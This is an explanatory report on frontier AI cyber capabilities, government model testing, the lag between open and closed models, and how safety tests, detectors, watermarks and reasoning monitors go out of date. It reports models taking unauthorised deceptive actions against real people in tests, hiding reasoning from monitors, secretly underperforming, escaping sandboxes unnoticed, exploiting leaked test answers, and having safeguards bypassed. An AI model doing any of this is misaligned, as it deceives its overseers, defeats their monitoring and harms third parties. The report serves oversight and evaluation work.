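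The government could let a few outsiders with security clearances examine the test and report whether it was fair, as it did with the Clipper chip's cipher in 1993. That review was too short to find how small the cipher's safety margin was, so reviewers of the test would need more time, and they would need to repeat the review whenever the test changed. Developers would still have to take someone's word for the result, but that would be better than relying on the NSA's alone.

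### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it does so by agreement with developers and does not license models. It publishes much of what it finds, including its evaluation of Mythos Preview. OpenAI lists the institute as one of the outside evaluators of how well GPT-6 Astra follows its intended goals and how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

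The institute has also disclosed its own failures. In July, during its cybersecurity tests, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It said it was building new network controls and real-time monitoring. The case shows that government testing carries its own risks, which outsiders can judge only if the tester reports them.

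Publishing its findings gives the institute influence without legal power, because customers and other governments can read them. Publication alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, since the US government acted even though the institute had helped test the safeguards before launch.

### Proposed laws

Anthropic wrote on the day of the recall that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have proposed several such processes. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

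| Proposal | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models | Discussion draft |

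The MONITOR Act would create the mandatory approval that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. All three would make a civilian department responsible, which addresses Trahan's complaint about the NSA, though that same department ordered the June recall. A new regulator would need staff who can judge a hacking test as well as the NSA's staff can, or permission to borrow the NSA's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to step in earlier. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Reviewing models during development would catch dangers that arise before release, such as the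 Hugging Face break-in. A check on finished products comes too late to prevent these. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. The plan is a proposal to lawmakers and has no legal force.

Any of these laws would take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, developers would work under the current mix of agreements, requests and export orders until the second half of 2028.

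## How long a restriction lasts

A government review can delay one company's model, but it doesn't affect people who can get the same capability elsewhere. A rival can build an equally capable model, or an open-weight developer can catch up and publish one. A developer can also train its own model on the restricted model's answers, and someone can steal or leak the model itself.

### Rivals and open-weight developers

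Among the top American AI companies, a lead in hacking ability may last only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines hacking tests into one score. OpenAI had almost certainly done most of GPT-5.5's training before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic could not have slowed OpenAI by withholding Mythos Preview.

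Companies with fewer chips usually take longer to catch up. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked both the chips and the data to compete at the frontier.

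Seven weeks later, on 14 August, the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped with the testing. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with almost no conditions.

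In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". They reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and had an interest in showing that its own caution was justified. The security company Irregular found more limited capabilities. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

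In June, Anthropic estimated that rivals would need 6 to 12 months to develop a comparable model. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, it took less than three months.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model to reproduce the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, because this costs much less than having a small model learn the same skills by trial and error. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from building competing models this way.

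How much a model learns from copying a stronger one depends on what the stronger model's outputs contain. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that copies picked up a model's style much better than its knowledge. Written-out reasoning is more useful to train on. In 2025 DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 samples, mostly worked solutions from its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. This is one reason some companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

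In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. To detect this kind of collection, a developer therefore has to notice that the accounts are working together. Outsiders can't check the accusation because Anthropic holds the records.

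Limited access slows distillation, since most developers can't query the model. Safeguards can also help on a public model, because a distilled model can't learn from answers that a classifier has blocked. This may partly explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause. But a developer with enough chips can train its model in the missing skill directly.

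### Leaked weights and unauthorised access

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. Two US senators later criticised Meta for taking too few precautions. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

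The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Recipients of limited releases can therefore be a bigger risk than outside thieves. The partners who use Mythos pose less of this risk because they don't hold its weights.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The claims about how much the group used the model came from an unnamed source.

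Two incidents in October raised fears of theft. Anthropic confirmed that researchers from the security startup Cathedral had entered some of its business systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The intrusion exposed some customer details but no model weights. Police also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights.

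Model weights are slow to steal partly because the files are large. If a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't protect against someone who steals the research instead. If a thief does get the weights, the restriction can end overnight, as it did for the NSA when its EternalBlue exploit was stolen.

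### Reading the lag from two curves

Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as high.

The scores below are from Epoch AI's cyber index.

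| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 157 | General release |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 165 | Named partners |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 162 | General release |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 160 | Open weights |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 171 | General release, with some uses limited |

GLM-5.3 scored 160. Closed models first passed that score on 7 April, when Mythos Preview raised the record from 157 to 165, so GLM-5.3's lag is measured from that date. By September, the best closed model was Astra, which scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.3.

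The measured length of a restriction depends on whether the count includes models that the public can't use, and on whether the time is measured to the release of the weights or to the day of measurement.

| Closed models counted | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| All | 143 days | 192 days |
| General release only | 127 days | 176 days |

Epoch AI published its own estimate on 16 October. The 192-day figure is consistent with the six to seven months Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The 143-day figure is more useful to defenders because it runs from the first partners' access to the day attackers could download GLM-5.3. In the earlier head-start example, 143 days would be enough time for the browser but not for the hospital library.

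The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed.

### The latest measurements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first cyber comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. The general estimates for 2026 include Epoch AI's, which covers January to May, and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026).

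| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, best open model each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

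These figures don't form a trend, because each source used different tests and rules. Epoch AI's four-month figure, for instance, comes from a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the best estimate of the open model's score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months.

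AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. AISI trusts the network result less because it used fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, which suggests it had narrowed by July.

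Other weaknesses in these measurements make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can train towards public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies also keep some of their best models off the market. If an index covers only public models, restricting a model can shorten the measured lag.

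### Why a general index can mislead

A model can trail closed models by different amounts in different skills. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December on general ability but one from February on hacking. The lag of about six months in general ability would therefore have overstated the time defenders had by about two months.

Kimi K3's score on Raschka's general index, by contrast, understated how far the model lagged in hacking. It was only 95 days behind on that index when it came out. But in a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

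An average score can also understate an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a similar run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so repeated attempts are cheap. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the attempts.

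An attacker also doesn't need the best model, only one good enough for the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the organization's researchers used GLM-5.3, which was months behind the best models, to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. They worked from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### How governments try to lengthen the lag

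The United States mostly tries to limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Export rules already restricted sales to China, but Chinese developers could still use advanced Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence to go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

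According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new model started 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the lag just before the next release would be about 8 months with releases every six months and about 14 months with yearly releases.

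If every Chinese open model disappeared, other developers would probably fill part of the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's measure, so the lag on that index would grow from three months to about six. To lengthen it further, the US government would also have to restrict American open models, which the White House's August framework does not do.

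The US government has also begun to act against distillation. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information about such campaigns with AI companies. That information could help the companies recognise accounts that move from one service to another. It's harder to stop a developer from using answers that customers have already posted online.

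On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

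The exemption makes sense because China could not recall GLM-5.3 anyway. The licensing could matter more for the next model, since it may let officials delay publication. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. If Beijing used these powers strictly, it could lengthen the open-weight lag more than the American chip rule does, but its simplified licensing suggests that it doesn't intend to.

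### Buying time or giving up the field

Supporters of restriction accept that it is temporary. Anthropic defends it by saying that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. Critics reply that restriction mainly burdens people who follow the rules. In June, Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders could not use Mythos at the very time open models were letting attackers run long hacking tasks out of sight. He expected a black market in hosting such models.

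Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, head of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

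The time may also have been worth less than Anthropic claimed. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence of new harm. Later that month, developers disclosed several critical flaws, including two in the web programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. The PHP case is weak evidence against open models because the researchers who reported the flaws had used OpenAI and Google models.

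GLM-5.3's quiet first month isn't conclusive either. Attackers may need more than a month to start using a new tool. Defenders also had almost five months beforehand to repair software with Mythos Preview, and nobody can observe what would have happened if both sides had got that ability in April.

The claim that restriction lets less careful developers take over the field is partly about business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But low prices probably attract more customers to open models than restrictions do. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved reliably.

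Withholding Mythos Preview also did little to help Z.ai build GLM-5.3, since an earlier public release would have given every developer more of the model's answers to copy. It more clearly harmed defenders who were left out and had to use weaker tools. A developer can reduce that harm by giving more defenders access while its lead lasts. Once an open model has the same skill, the restriction stops few attackers and still hinders defenders.

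## How safety tools go out of date

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones come from tests, and several tests that developers relied on at the start of 2026 were of little use by the end of the year. A test can lose its value when models reach the top of its scale or learn its answers in training. A detector can go out of date when its target changes, and a monitor can fail when newer models lose a behavior it depends on. An owner can also close a tool that still works. Unless it is closed, an outdated tool keeps producing results, so developers can easily go on trusting it.

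### Tests with no room left at the top

A test is saturated when models score too high on it to be told apart. Cybench, a public test, has 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions. In a typical puzzle, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string of text. Anthropic tested its models on 35 of the puzzles. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in the Mythos Preview system card, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer revealed enough about its best models.

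A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. Suppose the hardest problem in a test takes a skilled person eight hours. A model that can solve ten-hour problems and one that can solve hundred-hour problems will both get 100%.

A short test can also hide differences between models on puzzles of the same difficulty. A model that fails one such puzzle in 50 has a 49% chance of solving all 35, and a model that fails one in 1,000 has a 97% chance. The first model fails 20 times as often, but both would get perfect scores nearly half the time.

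Harder tests can show the difference between models again. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, and kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents, reports that Mythos Preview did much better on it than Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's models, with small gaps on Irregular's short tasks and a large gap on FrontierCyber.

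| Models compared | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Cybench: 100% and 100% | CyberGym: 67% and 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Short network attacks: 94% and 100% | FrontierCyber: 15% and 38% |

On Irregular's short tasks on evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra scored 52%. This near-tie is more informative than the tie on Cybench because neither model was close to the maximum score.

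A test can also stop measuring progress at a score below 100% if some of its grading is wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, so even a perfect model would have lost points. The company built a better grader and told the test's maintainer.

Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is, because the model refuses to answer some test questions. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a precaution and is considering retiring the test, which it thinks may be saturated.

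### Britain's simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Given the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

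AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, and it followed many of the security practices that real companies use.

GPT-6.2 Astra got through the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

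The result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with these models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions made the range easier, but AISI still needs a harder test to compare the strongest models.

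GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both always succeed on Zero Energy, but it still gives some information because AISI recorded how much effort each success took. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers who record only success or failure would miss this improvement.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking puzzles may be close to saturation and that tests should include human defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, so a model that beats one team in March and loses to another in June may not have got worse.

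The older ranges are still useful for testing weaker models. On average, Kimi K3 got only about halfway through a 32-step company network, so that network could still measure progress among open models after it had become too easy for the best closed ones.

### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes the answers to public tests, a problem called contamination. If a model has memorized the answers to half of a test's questions and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 70%, and no one can tell from the score alone which half it memorized.

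ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a description, the fix, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It earns partial credit for progress and full marks for taking control. Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

One of Astra's answers shows how memory can raise a score. Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw in the task, then recalled another flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. This skill could be useful to a real attacker facing old software, but the test was meant to measure whether a model could exploit the flaw it was given.

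The new set of 20 flaws that OpenAI built in response gave much lower scores, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists beside the old ones.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| New set, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and 20 is a small sample. The scoring may also differ, since OpenAI describes the new results in terms of taking full control and doesn't mention partial credit. Comparing the two models is more reliable because both took both tests. Astra scored about a quarter higher than Sol on the old test and seven times as high on the new one.

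The new set will also go out of date. All 20 flaws are already public, so a model whose training data runs past August 2026 may have been trained on descriptions of them. This kind of test needs new flaws for each generation of models.

Answers can also leak from a test's own files. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model was given five candidate proteins and had to work out which ones would attach to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. Some early versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test's software whose name included "single_true". If a model had to name exactly the right set, knowing this would raise its chance of guessing correctly from about 3% (one in 32 possible sets) to 20%. The final version of Astra scored zero, so the leak did not inflate its result, but it was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

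### From text detectors to watermarks

A detector of machine-written text relies on differences between how models and people write, and those differences shrink as models improve. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 detector on output from the full model, and it caught about 95% of that model's text. The training data included no text from later models, which wrote more like people.

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new classifier meant to work on text from many models. On a set of difficult English texts, it identified only 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95%, because the texts were harder and came from more sources, but the classifier was still too inaccurate for most practical uses. At those rates, if a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written,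 it would flag 26 of the machine-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Other companies kept selling detectors. Stanford researchers tested seven of them in 2023 and found that, on average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of machine-written text.

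A watermark avoids the problem of shrinking differences because the developer adds a difference on purpose. Researchers at the University of Maryland described a simple version in 2023. At each point in the text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count how often the text uses favoured words.

Ordinary text would use a watermark's favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose watermarked text uses them 70% of the time. A 200-word passage then has 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million ordinary passages. A 20-word passage has 14 instead of 10, and about 6% of ordinary passages would have at least that many. Watermarks therefore work much better on long texts. They also work poorly where the model has little choice of words,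 as in a list of capital cities.

Google has marked text from its Gemini models with a watermark, SynthID, since 2024, and uses related methods for images, sound and video. OpenAI also built a text watermark. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages but that OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI said people could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, and worried that watermarking would stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write. China has required AI services to label generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to mark such content in a form that software can read.

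A watermark can become less useful as people move to models without one, even though it shouldn't weaken just because a model writes better. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, so text without a watermark wasn't necessarily written by a person.

### Models that need to write less down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second model to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says these monitors typically review both a model's actions and its reasoning. This monitoring is part of what AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, or how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

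Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model has to write down its steps to solve a hard problem and doesn't adjust them for the reader. Models now meet both conditions less reliably. AISI told models to solve competition mathematics problems without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that take a good student about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, though AISI had warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In a separate test, AISI told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning. Astra did so in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse when the reasoning was long.

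To measure the effect on a monitor, OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but less than 11% of cases with Astra.

Checking a model's actions as well as its reasoning can partly make up for this. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. Once Astra knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of it, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw its actions still caught every attack. But a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test involves no suspicious action, and OpenAI's ordinary monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures on such a test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly underperformed.

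Monitors that check only a model's actions have also become less reliable. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

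The decline in monitorability seems to come from the same work that makes models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text more accurately after their initial training can also solve harder problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as it scales them up.

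AISI had expected this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Reading a model's internal activity could replace reading its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, announced on 3 December that it would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into work that could improve safety within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not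 yet consider them reliable enough as the main defence, so developers have to keep using written reasoning while giving it less weight.

### Perspective API: a working tool that its owner is closing

Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective API in 2017. It scores online comments from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find them toxic. News sites have used it to sort comments for moderators, and AI researchers to measure how often language models produce abuse. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement.

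General language models can now judge comments too, which may make a specialised service like Perspective harder to justify, even though it hasn't failed in the way OpenAI's text classifier did. A small news site that used Perspective for free now has to choose, test and perhaps pay for a replacement.

After Perspective closes, nobody outside Google will be able to run even its newest version, so researchers will be unable to repeat old measurements. Repeating them was already difficult because Google retrained the system from time to time, and the same comment could get a different score a year later. In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore text from a well-known comparison of language models, and the models' ranking changed.

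Jigsaw published nearly two million labelled comments, and other developers have used its data to train free substitutes for Perspective, such as Detoxify. These can do much of the same work, but their scores won't match Perspective's. By contrast, anyone can still run OpenAI's GPT-2 detector because OpenAI published its weights, but it is of little use on modern text.

### When to publish a safety tool

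If a developer or institute publishes the questions from a test it still uses, other developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. If it publishes a working filter, attackers can practise against their own copy. Suppose one in 1,000 jailbreak attempts gets past the filter. An attacker using the developer's service would probably lose several accounts before an attempt succeeded, but could try a million variations overnight on a private copy without anyone noticing.

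Keeping everything secret also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see and smaller developers have to build their own tools. Publishing Cybench let every developer use the same puzzles, which made their early results easier to compare.

Publishing a tool does much less harm once it is retired, because training on an old test no longer spoils any current result. A biology test may still contain dangerous information, though, and an old filter may share weaknesses with its replacement. Twenty-one of the 22 challenges in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench use flaws that nobody had fixed when OpenAI tested Astra, so OpenAI is withholding the details while it reports the flaws. It could publish those challenges more safely after users have installed the fixes.

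Several recent releases avoid part of the problem by publishing tools without the secret material used with them. In June 2026, AISI added to Inspect, its open toolkit for running tests, by releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. Other testers can use the software with their own questions. In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight safety classifiers that check text against whatever written policy the user supplies. An attacker can study the classifier but may not know a particular company's policy. The same month, Anthropic released Petri, a program in which an AI agent plays out invented situations with another model to look for bad behaviour. People can write new situations when models start to recognise the old ones.

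| Tool | What is public | What stays secret | How it is most likely to go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | The puzzles and the scoring | Nothing | Saturation and contamination |
| OpenAI's 20-flaw set | The scores, and the flaws themselves | The finished test | Newer training data includes the flaws |
| Inspect | The software | Each tester's own questions | Its maintainers stop updating it |
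| SynthID for text | The method | Google's keys | People reword the text or use unmarked models |
| The NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 | That they exist | The questions, threshold and scores | Saturation that outsiders cannot see |

Classifying a test reduces the risk of contamination but does not eliminate it. If officials test a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions unless the agreement prevents it. Secrecy also does not prevent saturation. If every new model got full marks on the NSA's tests, the agency would know that it needed harder ones, but Congress and the public might not. The NSA could publish the date of the last revision and whether any model has reached the top score without revealing any questions.

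The best choice also depends on what a test measures. Training a model on a published hacking test makes its score misleading. AISI's RealityTest checks whether an AI system admits to being an AI when a user asks. If a developer trained its model on such questions, the score would become less informative, but more users would probably get an honest answer.

### How to retire a tool

A developer should have a replacement in place before it drops a test. When OpenAI retired two tests of biological design, it introduced three new ones based on unpublished laboratory results. One of the retired tests was the leaky protein test, and the other used an older AI model to score DNA sequences. OpenAI expected that it would become hard to tell whether a new model was better at biology or had learned to copy the older model's mistakes. The Coast Guard likewise kept its last GPS correction stations until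 ships had other systems to use.

It also helps to run the old and new tools together for a while. OpenAI reported Astra's results on the old biology tests one last time alongside the new ones. It also tested both Sol and Astra on the old ExploitBench and the new set, so readers can see that the new set is harder. If it had tested Sol only on the old set and Astra only on the new one, Astra's 39.0% would have looked like a fall from Sol's 78.5%. The overlap can be longer for security standards, since people have to replace equipment. NIST kept DES for about four years after adopting AES.

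Old results need an expiry label because people will keep quoting them. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and questions have changed. A reader who finds only the earlier document won't see that warning. It would be safer to mark the old result itself with the date it expired and the reason. For example, one monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures. That result is still good evidence about Sol, but it expired as evidence about OpenAI's best model when Astra replaced Sol.
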